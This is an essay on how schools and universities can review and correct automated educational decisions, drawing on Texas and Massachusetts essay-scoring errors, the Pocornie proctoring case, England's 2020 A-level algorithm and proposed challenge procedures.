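When a detector flags an essay, the reviewer has to decide who wrote it. With an automated mark, the reviewer usually has to decide how good the work is; with an exam-monitoring flag, what the student was doing at a particular moment; and with a predicted grade, whether other people's results are a fair guide to this student's. The reviewer should also ask which other students the same fault could have affected, because software tends to repeat its mistakes.

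### How people check automated marks

The Texas Education Agency requires its scoring engine to agree with human scorers as often as human scorers agree with each other, and to produce a similar spread of scores. This is a sensible test of the engine as a whole, but an engine that passes it could still give one pupil's good essay a zero.

States therefore also have people mark a sample of the answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers nearly 9.7 million answers. About 10% went to human scorers at random, which shows how well the engine performs in general. Human scorers also got the low-confidence and unusual answers, where mistakes are most likely. Essays of fewer than nine words got a zero without any human check. Most probably deserved it, but a pupil whose computer saved only the first line could have got the same zero.

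In Massachusetts, software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, according to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. People check 10% of these essays, so the other 90% are scored only by software. In grade 10, software and a person each score every essay.

University students may not know that software marked their work. *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education* (Flores, Cline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from California State University Channel Islands, says that the university, like most others, has no formal policy on lecturers' use of AI for grading. It recommends telling students when and how AI contributes to a grade, and holding lecturers and institutions responsible for the result. It also points out that nobody can yet say precisely how modern AI systems assess a piece of work. A student is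 therefore better off asking for a re-mark against the marking criteria than for an explanation of the software.

### Re-marking without seeing the machine's mark

A re-marker who knows that software gave an essay 52 will probably ask whether 52 is defensible. It usually is, since two competent markers can easily differ by several marks. Without the software's mark, the re-marker has to use the essay and the marking criteria to decide what the essay is worth. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues support having people judge the work before they see the software's output, for marks as well as for detector reports. Texas does not show its human scorers the engine's score, so that they judge independently.

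Hiding the first mark also makes the second mark better evidence. If a re-marker has seen the 52 and gives a 53, the two marks may be close only because the first influenced the second.

The university then needs a rule for when the two marks differ. Suppose the re-marker gives the essay 58. Texas's rule would use that human score, while averaging the two marks would give 55. A university could also bring in another marker when the gap is large, as Virginia Tech does with admissions essays. The human mark seems fairest if no person had read the essay before, because the software's mark was only a prediction of what a person would give. The university should choose its rule before anyone asks for a re-mark, so that staff cannot pick whichever one changes the mark least.

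It would also help if the re-marker did not know which essays students had challenged. Knowing that a family has paid for a second opinion might make a marker generous or irritated. Mixing challenged essays with unchallenged ones would be an inexpensive way to prevent this.

Once the re-marker has decided on a mark, someone should compare it with the software's. A gap of six marks out of 100 is ordinary, but if the software gave zero to an essay that the re-marker gave 70, the software probably malfunctioned.

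### The Massachusetts scoring error

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state tests, known as MCAS, did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. She re-rated a third essay from zero to six out of seven.

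The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong score because of what the education department called a temporary technical issue. That is nearly ten essays for each of the 145 affected districts, though the department said the average was one or two students per district.

A random 10% check should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, yet the department learned of the problem while schools were reviewing preliminary results. The check may not have revealed the problem because 140 bad scores among 75,000 would lower the overall rate of agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss if the people running the check look mainly at averages. The teacher could see the error because a good essay had a zero.

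Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of essays may not be enough for results this important. A larger sample would catch more faulty scores. The state could also learn more from its current sample by investigating every very large gap between the software's score and a person's, such as an essay that goes from zero to six, and looking for similar errors in other essays.

The state sends schools preliminary results so that they can report discrepancies before families get the full reports in the autumn. This worked here because a teacher compared essays with scores in mid-July, and the department said it had resolved the issue by early August. A pupil whose teacher was on holiday did not have that protection.

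### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has far more individual challenges. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 reviews, about one for every five requests.

Results varied widely between districts, partly because districts used different methods to choose which tests to submit. The 2026 district figures in the table come from KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from the Longview News-Journal.

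| Where and when | Tests submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% improved |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | About 37% gained points |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026 | 597 | 144 scores changed (24%) |
| Northside, 2026 | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level |
| Somerset, 2026 | 4 | 3 scores rose |

The fee for an unsuccessful request is $50. According to *Reporting Events*, the Texas Education Agency's guide for testing staff, the agency bills the district, which has to include a purchase order number with the request. At $50 each, the 453 unchanged tests in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City would cost the district $22,650. If the agency charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts would owe about $2.6 million. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

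Paying for a rescore can be worthwhile. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing it. As a result, some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The 37 unsuccessful requests would have cost the district $1,850, at $50 each. Ben Jones, the principal, told the Longview News-Journal that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50 themselves.

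Pupils therefore depend on districts to request rescoring, and districts have their own reasons for doing so. Test results affect the A-to-F ratings that Texas gives its schools. North East, a district in San Antonio, submitted no requests in 2026 because it concluded that rescoring would not improve scores or school ratings. Northside used a model to choose schools for additional requests and submitted tests from only one. Neither approach is unreasonable for a district with a budget, but neither helps a pupil with one badly scored essay at a school that wasn't chosen.

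A successful challenge can also come too late, because rescored results arrive weeks after the school year ends. In 2025, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, the first published ratings for schools in Arlington did not account for 4,370 rescoring requests that the district said it had submitted on time.

### What the Texas corrections prove

A group of Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests, citing successful rescores as evidence that automated scoring was unreliable. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the claims in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). It said a rescore shows whether the software and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state had called testing experts who supported automated scoring, and the districts had called none.

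The court had a good point about the figures. Suppose two fair markers give different scores to 40% of essays, and the second marker's score is higher in half of those cases. Rescoring would then raise 20% of the scores even if nothing had gone wrong. The second score would be lower for another 20%, but the results wouldn't show this because Texas never lowers a score on review. The statewide result for 2026, about one increase for every five requests, is similar to this invented example.

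Ordinary disagreement is a much weaker explanation for the changes in third-graders' scores in 2025. Dallas submitted about 450 of their tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Teachers may have been good at spotting underscored essays, but that would still mean many essays had been badly underscored. These figures don't settle whether the software had a particular problem with third-graders. To find out, the state should have checked essays that nobody had submitted.

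Asking for a human marker does not guarantee a better mark either. People had given the original score in 42% of the corrections in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of the answers. Per answer, the state corrected human scores roughly twice as often as computer scores. This is a reason not to assume that software caused most of the mistakes, but it does not prove that people are worse markers, because they get many of the unusual and borderline answers, and districts choose what to submit.

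Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays, without a request, if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that state law requires this from the 2027–28 school year and that the agency started early. In Northside, the process affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

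Automatic rescoring spares families the fee and the need to know the rules, but it is designed to catch small mistakes near a boundary. It could miss a larger error, such as a zero for an essay worth eight points, because that error may leave the pupil well below the next level. The pupil would then have to rely on somebody noticing the mistake.

### Identity checks, movement flags and activity logs

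Exam-monitoring software can disrupt an exam even when there is no misconduct allegation for a panel to decide. An identity check may involve face detection, which looks for a face in the webcam picture, or face recognition, which compares that face with a stored photograph. If the software cannot find a face, the student may start late or have to restart. A reviewer should find out how much time the student lost and whether they need extra marks to make up for it, a new sitting or a different way of proving who they are.

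For gaze and movement flags, the reviewer has to watch the recording, including the minutes before and after the flag. A student who looks down may be reading a phone or their own rough work. Comparing the flagged moment with the rest of the exam also helps, because someone who stares at the ceiling whenever they think will probably do it during easy questions too. Some disabilities cause movements the student cannot control. If the university no longer has the recording, a note that the student looked away proves very little on its own.

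Activity logs record events on a computer, such as logging in, switching applications and submitting answers. The recorded times are often accurate, so explaining an entry will usually help a student more than denying it.

### Robin Pocornie and VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic using the monitoring software Proctorio, which sometimes failed to find her face. DUB's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reports error messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and that the software occasionally ejected her from the exam. She had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’*. Pocornie, who is black, suspected that the software failed to find her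 face because of her skin colour.

She complained to the university, which denied any discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that VU asked Proctorio, which said an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software. VU blamed an unstable internet connection and said no other student had made a similar complaint about skin colour. The lack of similar complaints was a weak argument, because a student whose login fails can't tell why and may well blame the connection too.

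Pocornie took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decided in December 2022 that discrimination was plausible and that VU had to show that the software did not discriminate. NL Times' *Anti-cheating webcam software may have discriminated based on skin color* (2022) reports that this was the first time the institute had found it plausible that an algorithm had discriminated against a person. It made sense to put the burden on VU because the university could compare her logins with everyone else's much more easily than a student could.

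In its final ruling on 17 October 2023, the institute cleared VU over the software. It found that Pocornie had experienced no more problems than other students. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that her slow login and the restart had causes unrelated to skin colour, such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses.

However, the institute attributed VU's delay in dealing with her complaint to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, says the same in its headline, *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says only that it did not handle the complaint "with sufficient care". VU apologised and promised to review its complaints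 procedures. The ruling was not binding, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*.

VU describes the finding on the software as applying to "this individual case", and it should not be generalised. Black students as a group could have more trouble with the software than average even if one black student did not. To test that, VU would have to compare the software's failure rates between groups across many exams, accounting for lighting and internet connections.

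Pocornie's complaint was also reasonable whether or not she was right about the cause. Her exams kept being interrupted, and the university could have offered her another way to sit them without first working out whether the software was biased.

### An exam finished in under four minutes

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Academic misconduct* (2023) describes case CS022305, in which login records showed that a student had completed an online assessment in under four minutes. Other students had also finished very quickly, and they admitted that classmates who took the assessment earlier had shared information about the questions in a WhatsApp group.

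The student met two investigating officers and gave a different explanation. They said staff had told students they could paste text from other documents into the answer boxes, so the student had drafted answers to likely questions and quickly adapted them during the assessment. They also said they were not in any WhatsApp group with the other students. Their tutor agreed that they did not engage with others on the course.

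The officers then made the student sit a mock exam on the spot. The tutor eventually stepped in to end the meeting, and afterwards the student sought emergency medical help because of suicidal thoughts. The officers decided that the student had seen the questions in advance. They gave this student a heavier penalty than others because the student had not "confessed". The provider rejected the student's appeal.

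The student also complained about the officers' conduct, which the student believed was racist, noting that white students had received lighter penalties. The provider initially found no evidence of racism but criticised how the officers had done their job and recommended training. It did not apologise or consider whether these failings had made the misconduct finding unfair.

The OIA found the complaint Justified. The officers had no training, had not followed the correct stages and lacked the academic expertise to test the student's ability. They had not properly explored the student's explanation or asked important questions. The OIA recommended an apology from a senior member of staff, £6,000 in compensation and the removal of the finding from the student's record. It also told the provider to review its procedures.

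Nobody needed to doubt the login record. Four minutes is far too short to write the answers from scratch, but it could be long enough to paste in prepared ones. The time therefore shows that the student probably had text ready, which they admitted, but it is almost no evidence of whether they had seen the questions.

The officers could have asked for the draft answers and checked when the student wrote them. Drafts on topics that never came up would support the student, because someone who knew the questions would be unlikely to prepare for others, while drafts that matched unusual details in the questions would count against them. The time at which the student opened the assessment would also matter, because the questions could not have leaked before someone had seen them. The officers would have learned much more from these checks than from a surprise exam, without causing the distress.

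### England's 2020 A-level grades

Many English pupils take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the results to decide who gets a place. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, its model then used the ranking but not the estimated grades.

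The model started with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams, mostly GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. Ofqual's interim report on the model gave the calculation for each grade, which simplifies to:

predicted share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got the grade. q is the share of the 2020 pupils who would get it if they performed like pupils nationally with the same GCSE results, and p is the same estimate for the earlier pupils. r is the proportion of the 2020 pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match. The model then allocated grades in rank order, with an adjustment to keep national results close to those of previous years.

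In an invented example, a school has 20 chemistry pupils, and 5% of its earlier pupils got an A or better. Based on national data, 11% of this year's pupils and 10% of the earlier ones would be expected to get those grades, and Ofqual can match all the pupils to their past exam results. The school's predicted share is 5 + (11 − 10) = 6%, or 1.2 pupils, so there is room for about one A. If two pupils are working at that level, the one the school ranked second will probably get a B.

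That second pupil might have excellent coursework, an A in the mock exam and a teacher who would confirm both. None of this would change the result, because the model had no input for it. A higher rank would help the pupil only by taking the A from the pupil ranked above. Accurate evidence of what a pupil could do therefore could not refute the calculation, which described how pupils at that school tended to perform.

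Groups of five or fewer students kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data for the statistics, and slightly larger groups got a mixture of teachers' and statistical grades. Teachers' grades were higher on average, so this helped schools with small classes, including many private schools.

When pupils got their results on 13 August 2020, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Only schools could appeal, on limited grounds such as incorrect data or past results that were a poor guide to the current pupils. Pupils could not use an appeal to dispute the grade or rank their teachers had given them.

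Protests followed. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades on 11 August, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give pupils in England the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to GCSE results, which came out that week.

The reversal corrected hundreds of thousands of grades without anyone having to appeal, but it was unfair in other ways. About 38% of A-level grades were now an A or A*, up from about 25% the year before. Pupils with cautious teachers lost out to pupils with generous ones, and some universities had already filled places on popular courses. Ofqual had reasonably tried to prevent that kind of grade inflation. Its model kept the national distribution of grades believable, but was much less suited to assessing what an individual pupil had achieved.

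### Predictions that schools and universities use now

A pupil has a better chance of correcting a prediction based on their own records, such as one from Montana's dropout model. If a school has mistakenly added another pupil's absences to those records, somebody can correct the error and recalculate the risk.

Even if the data is right, the pupil can give school officials information that the model lacks. A month of absences after an operation means something different from a month of skipping school, though the model may give both pupils a risk of 0.20. The reviewer only has to decide whether this pupil needs a mentor, and can do that without proving the 0.20 wrong.

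It is harder for an applicant to challenge Virginia Tech's admissions system, which brings in a second person only when the AI model and the first reader differ by more than two points. If the model consistently scored essays with an unusual structure two points lower than a person would, that difference alone would never trigger a second reading, and an applicant who doesn't know the scores could not point to it. The university could check for such a pattern by having a second person read a random sample of the essays on which the two scores were close.

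### Correcting one result or all of them

A reviewer who corrects an outcome should record what caused the mistake, because the cause determines who else needs checking. If staff entered one student's attendance under another's name, correcting those two records is probably enough. If a software update dropped the last page of some essays, the university has to find every essay the updated software processed, whether or not the student complained.

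Texas made a correction of the second kind in September 2026. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit for short typed answers on the reading tests, after experts reviewed answers that did not quite fit the original marking rules. In the agency's example, the experts might accept "ferst" for "first". Nobody had to request the change or pay $50, and the state updated the affected school ratings without an appeal. The automated scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, which shows that a marking fault can affect thousands of students even when AI is not involved.

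The cause is often unclear at first. When it is, a university can have people mark a random sample of unchallenged work without seeing the original scores. These markers should be free to lower scores as well as raise them, even if the university has promised not to lower anyone's actual result.

Suppose that re-markers look at 400 essays and give 80 of them a different score. If the software marks as generously as the re-markers, about 40 scores should go up and 40 down. If 60 go up and 20 go down, a split that favourable to the students would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 such samples. The re-markers might be more generous than the people whose marks trained the software, so the university should also have the re-markers mark some of the original training essays. If their marks match the original ones, the software is too harsh and every essay it marked needs to be reviewed.

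A random sample can still miss a rare fault. In Massachusetts, the error affected about one essay in 535, so a sample of 400 would have had a 47% chance of including no affected essays. A better way to find such a fault is to start from the one confirmed mistake and search for results with the same features, such as a zero for a full-length essay.

Correcting an error for a whole group can also harm people who had nothing to do with it. Raising a thousand pupils' test scores doesn't lower anyone else's, but when applicants are ranked for a limited number of places, moving one up moves another down. A university that discovers such an error after making offers may have to create extra places, because withdrawing an offer would penalise an applicant for the software's mistake.

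## Intake, deadlines, remedies and records

Most of the steps needed to challenge a decision already exist somewhere, usually in an appeal or complaint process. A university could borrow those and add the missing ones. All the time limits in the right-hand column are proposals.

| Step | Existing practice | What a challenge route would add |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | British law requires it for significant decisions that are solely automated | The university tells every student whose outcome software influenced |
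| Request | Adelaide University has an online form, but students must show grounds | No grounds, and a form that takes ten minutes |
| Acknowledgement | Adelaide sends one by email | A named contact and a decision date, within one working day |
| Pause | At Adelaide, academic progress continues as normal during an appeal | No penalty, hold or lower mark takes effect until the review ends |
| Review | An Adelaide review officer considers eligible applications | Somebody new re-examines the work within 10 working days |
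| Reasons | Adelaide gives written reasons | The reasons state what the reviewer examined besides the software's output |
| Correction | Courts and ombudsmen can lead a university to clear a record | One person corrects every affected record within five working days |
| Formal appeal | Adelaide allows 20 working days after a review outcome | The same, wherever the student is |

Suppose marking software gives a geography report 38, two marks below a pass. The student sees the mark on a Monday, with a note saying that software produced it and nobody has read the report. On Tuesday she fills in the form: "The comments don't mention anything after page 3. My analysis is on pages 4 to 6. Please could someone read the whole report?" Her fail stays provisional, so she does not have to register for the August resit. A lecturer who has not seen the 38 reads all six pages and gives the report 61. The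 university changes the mark, explains why in a paragraph and starts looking for other reports that the software did not process in full.

She did not need to know how the software worked or allege a procedural irregularity. She only had to notice that something was missing.

### What to tell the student

Researchers use "contestability" to mean that a system is designed to let people dispute its decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it protects individuals and expected much the same processes as for disputing a human decision. This supports adapting existing university procedures instead of creating new ones. However, most responses came from academics and companies, who may not want the same things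 as a student disputing a mark.

The paper also cites research on American state governments that failed to tell people about an algorithmic decision, explain it properly or say how to appeal. A student in any of these situations may never reach the form. When the university issues a result, it should therefore name the software, explain what its output means and what a person did with it, and link to the form. McQuillen, Wells and Potter (2025), in *AI in academic investigations*, similarly recommend that a university investigating misconduct tell students how it used AI tools and let them challenge the evidence those tools produced.

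An explanation of the software's reasoning may not help much. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the ability to alter a past decision and points out that the source of an error can lie outside the model's internal logic. In the case of the geography report, even a perfect account of how the software scored three pages would not cover the three it never received. The same paper suggests that information about a model's uncertainty can help someone argue for overturning a decision, even though it does not explain the decision.

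*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which someone can contest a decision. At the highest level, the decision is wrong about the person, such as a finding that a student used AI when she did not. At the next level, the available information did not warrant the decision. The paper argues that explanations of a model, even combined with human intuition, cannot establish either kind of error. They can show only that the model is inaccurate on cases close to the disputed one, or that a similar case would be open to challenge.

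Other evidence can help a student more. One example in the paper is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models give different answers about the same case. If two detectors with similar error rates disagree about an essay, the student can argue that the score did not justify the accusation. Her drafts are even stronger evidence because they bear on whether she wrote the essay. A university should therefore disclose the detector's version and error rates, and let the student submit any evidence she has.

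### The request and the deadline

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, describe a study of social media users who had trouble contesting the removal of their posts. The users complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no way to reach a person. The paper also cites older research in which people saw slow and costly procedures as less fair, and thought appeals were fairer when someone new decided them.

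The form needs to ask only which outcome the student disputes, what seems wrong, what she would like to happen, and whether she needs any adjustments. Adelaide asks applicants for the key events, the people involved and documents supporting each claim. That is reasonable for the last stage inside a university, but a lot to ask of someone reporting three missing pages. Students who find writing difficult should be able to make the request by phone or in person.

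Students should have ten working days to challenge a decision, the same limit that applies to Adelaide's reviews of final grades. The period should start when the student learns that software was involved. Otherwise, a student who finds out in June that software marked her January essay would have missed the deadline before she knew about the software.

The university needs a deadline too. *Trends in complaints* reports that 20% of the complaints the OIA closed in 2025 were not eligible for review, and that 70% of those had come too early. That is about 550 complaints that reached the ombudsman before the university had finished its own procedure. Most came from students who had started that procedure and felt they had waited too long for a decision.

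The institution should explain in its acknowledgement what happens if it misses the decision date. The University of Cambridge's *2024-25 OSCCA Annual Report* lists an agreed escalation process for when somebody does not respond. In a challenge route, a senior member of staff could take over the case on the eleventh day, and the student could choose to go straight to a formal appeal instead. A stricter rule would cancel any flag that staff had not reviewed in time. This would give staff a reason to hurry, but it would also clear some students who had cheated, just because their cases arrived in a busy week.

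### Pausing the consequences

During the review, a flagged essay should get a normal provisional mark, and a disputed automated fail should not stop the student from taking the next module. The student's transcript should not mention an investigation.

Pausing a decision during a review lets some students who broke the rules continue for two more weeks. The university can reverse that later, but it cannot give back a job that a student lost because her transcript was marked "results withheld". The case for a pause is weaker if the disputed result is the only evidence that a nursing student can calculate drug doses safely. The university could then postpone her placement without changing her record, and prioritize her case for review.

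Pausing a result can delay a student's progress if an exam board is about to decide who graduates, so staff should deal with those cases first too. If they cannot finish in time, the board could confirm everything except the disputed mark.

### Remedies

The reviewer should be able to withdraw a flag, replace a mark, correct data or arrange another sitting. In the geography case, changing 38 to 61 in the marks database still leaves the module result and the student's average wrong. Somebody may also have booked her resit, told her tutor that she failed and reported the fail to a scholarship office. A dropout-prediction model may have used the fail to raise her risk score. One member of staff should list these records and confirm to her in writing that each is correct.

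The list matters because the worst consequence may be only an indirect result of the software's output. If an office had corrected only the zero for the student at the University of North Georgia, she could still have been left without her scholarship.

A student who missed a placement or paid for a resit because of a wrong decision may need an apology, a refund or compensation as well as a corrected record. A reviewer who is good at assessing essays has no particular skill in valuing a lost placement, so the institution should pass these claims from the challenge route to the complaints procedure. It should also pass on the finding that the outcome was wrong, so that the student does not have to prove the mistake again.

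If the reviewer confirms the outcome, the student can still appeal. The letter should give the appeal deadline as a date, because students can easily miscount working days.

### What American universities publish

The audit by Teleki and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether students can find rules like these. They chose 79 American universities that varied in region, type and research activity, and collected links to the universities' AI policies and related pages in December 2025. Three paid annotators per university then looked for 11 items on those pages and the pages they linked to, spending no more than five minutes on each. The annotators could not use outside searches.

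Two of the items concerned detectors. One was whether the university restricts, discourages or warns against using them. The other was whether misconduct decisions require human review and cannot rest solely on a detector. An item scored 1 if it was clearly present, 0.5 if it was partly present, and 0 if it was absent, unclear or contradictory, or if the annotator ran out of time. Each university's total was the average of its item scores multiplied by 100.

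The University of New Hampshire scored highest, at 81.8, and Creighton University and the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth scored lowest, at 27.3. Universities, including the high scorers, generally did better on defining AI use and supporting staff than on governing detectors or gathering feedback. Strength in AI research made little difference to the scores. Saint Louis University warned staff that detectors can misidentify work. Nova Southeastern University directed its staff to ZeroGPT, one of the detectors that Orion Newby's parents used, and repeated the company's claim of at least 99% accuracy.

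The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.26 for individual items. Teleki and colleagues treat this disagreement as a sign that the policies are unclear. That is partly fair, since a student with five minutes to read a policy would be confused too, but the annotators, who earned $12 an hour, may also have skimmed the pages. When two doctoral students repeated the exercise for 10 universities, the paid annotators' scores were 0.10 higher than theirs on a scale from 0 to 1, so the published totals may be slightly too high.

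The ranking is too sensitive to small changes to use as a league table. If one annotator had changed one answer from absent to present, the university in 41st place would have tied with those ranked 29th to 35th. The broader finding, that universities publish more about the rules than about procedure, held across the different kinds of university the researchers compared.

The audit covered only public documents, so it missed anything behind a student login. It also left out departments' own pages, where many universities put their AI guidance. A low score therefore does not prove that a university has no procedure. None of the 11 items covered whether a student could challenge a flag, so the paper's statement that most universities publish no guidance on recourse goes beyond what its scores support.

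Teleki and colleagues recommend that universities publish how they use detectors, the limits of those tools, how to appeal and who is responsible. When they had an AI model repeat the audit, it ranked the University of Notre Dame 77th, while the human annotators had ranked it fifth. A student who asks a chatbot how to challenge a flag should check the answer on the university's website.

A university could test its own pages in an afternoon by giving a few students five minutes to find the form.

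### How much work it would be

Suppose that students at a large university submit 160,000 pieces of work a year, which could be 20,000 students with eight each. A detector flags 2% of them. A member of staff spends 20 minutes on a first reading of each flagged piece and closes three-quarters of the cases. The other quarter proceed to a two-hour review. The total is:

160,000 × 0.02 × (⅓ + 2 × 0.25) ≈ 2,670 hours

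That is 3,200 flags, which require about 1,070 hours of first readings and 1,600 hours of reviews. At 50 minutes per flag, the total is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Some of this work is not extra, because somebody should read the essays anyway to mark them.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the total is much more sensitive to some than to others.

| Assumptions | Flags | Reviews | Staff hours |
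|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,200 | 800 | 2,670 |
| Each review takes three hours | 3,200 | 800 | 3,470 |
| Half the flags proceed | 3,200 | 1,600 | 4,270 |
| The detector flags 5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,670 |
| The detector flags 15% | 24,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |

The last row is plausible because it matches Turnitin's figure for recent essays that are mostly AI-generated. A university that treated each of those essays as a possible offence would need about 12 people working full time to read and review flags. It could reduce that number by running the detector only on assignments that ban AI, which would save far more time than asking reviewers to read faster.

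If a detector with the 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from the earlier examples flagged 2% of all work, about half of its flags would be wrong. Around 1,600 of the 3,200 flags would then fall on human-written work, so 50 minutes seems a modest amount of time to spend on each.

The estimate leaves out misconduct hearings, formal appeals, staff training and the time students and their advisers spend. It also leaves out challenges to automated marks, which could be far more numerous. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports 185 appeals for about 850 papers, more than one for every five papers. Almost any student might appeal in the hope of a few more marks, whereas students have little reason to contest a flag that staff have already closed. A university that introduces automated marking should try the appeal route on one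 course before promising it to all students.

### Department, central office or ombudsman

A department can usually handle a challenge fastest because its staff know the assignment and can judge the work. A simple mistake may take one of them ten minutes to fix. But the reviewer may share an office with the lecturer who trusted the software. Departments may also treat similar cases differently, and staff who see four incorrect flags a year can't know that 30 other departments had the same problem.

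A central office can notice patterns across cases. It can also train a few people to read detector reports properly, which is more realistic than training every lecturer, and it has less reason to protect a particular colleague. However, it lacks the subject knowledge to judge a geography report, for example, and has to ask the department for documents. The OIA reports that even providers with well-resourced central complaints teams can face delays while they gather information from the department. It advises providers to keep enough local staff, because slow local responses push students into formal procedures.

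An ombudsman is the most independent of the three, but is much too slow and expensive for a first review. The OIA took 81 days on average to handle a complaint in 2025, down from 125 in 2023. Each case cost it about £1,700, according to Times Higher Education's *Financial crisis drives student complaints to record high*. At that price, the 800 reviews in the estimate would cost £1.36 million. They would also equal almost a fifth of the 4,234 complaints that the OIA received from all of England and Wales in 2025. An ombudsman also generally cannot replace academic judgement, so it could not have given the geography report 61.

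The best arrangement is probably to split the job between a central office and a subject specialist. The office would receive the form, start the time limit, pause the consequences of the decision and keep the records. It would then send the work to a specialist who had no part in the original decision. The student could still go to the ombudsman after a formal appeal. A small college with only one geographer could swap reviewers with another college, though it would have to pay for the reviewer's time and protect the student's data.

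### Records that reveal repeated errors

For every flag, the office should record the software and its version, the assignment, what the first reader decided and how long that took. For every challenge, it should add the outcome, the cause of any mistake and the date staff finished correcting the student's records. It should keep equivalent records for automated marks, exam-monitoring alerts and predictions.

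When a university withdraws an AI detector's flag after a student challenges it, staff should record the outcome as a withdrawal and count it alongside reversals. This category is easy to leave out. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, the service for defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Several were frustrated that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn software evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool closely. A university might likewise drop a flag when a student asks for the detector's error rate. If staff record the case only as "closed", anyone reviewing the records later won't know that the flag was withdrawn after a challenge.

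Average times can also mislead. If nine challenges take five days each and one takes 105, the average is 15 days, which matches none of the cases. The office should publish the median and the number of cases that missed the deadline.

Comparing groups of students requires more data than a reversal rate. In this invented example, the flags come from the 160,000 submissions in the workload estimate, and not every student whose case proceeds asks for a review.

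| | Home students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Flags | 1,800 (1.5%) | 1,400 (3.5%) |
| Flags that proceed | 450 | 350 |
| Challenges | 225 (50% of those) | 70 (20% of those) |
| Reversals | 45 (20% of challenges) | 28 (40% of challenges) |

Reversals as a share of the flags that proceed are similar for home students (10%) and international students (8%), but these figures hide large differences between the groups. The detector flags international students' work more than twice as often. They challenge much less often, and win twice as often when they do. If they had challenged as often as home students and kept their own success rate, they would have won 70 reversals instead of 28. The real number would probably be lower, because the students who challenge now may have the strongest cases.

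Small departments cannot make this comparison alone. With a tenth of these numbers, it would rest on about three reversals out of seven challenges, and chance could easily explain the difference. The central office should pool results across departments and, if necessary, across several years, but keep results for different versions of the software separate.

Someone also has to act on the figures. McQuillen and colleagues recommend routinely checking AI outputs for bias and reporting problems to whoever is responsible for the system. A sensible rule would require that person to look for similar cases whenever two reversals had the same cause. A university could add some outside pressure by publishing a yearly summary of the number, type and outcome of the challenges it receives, as the OIA already does for the complaints it handles about each provider.

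### Privacy

These records could harm the students they are meant to protect, because a list of everyone whose work a detector has flagged looks like a list of suspects, even if staff closed every case. Reviewers should not see a student's earlier closed flags unless the student wants to cite them.

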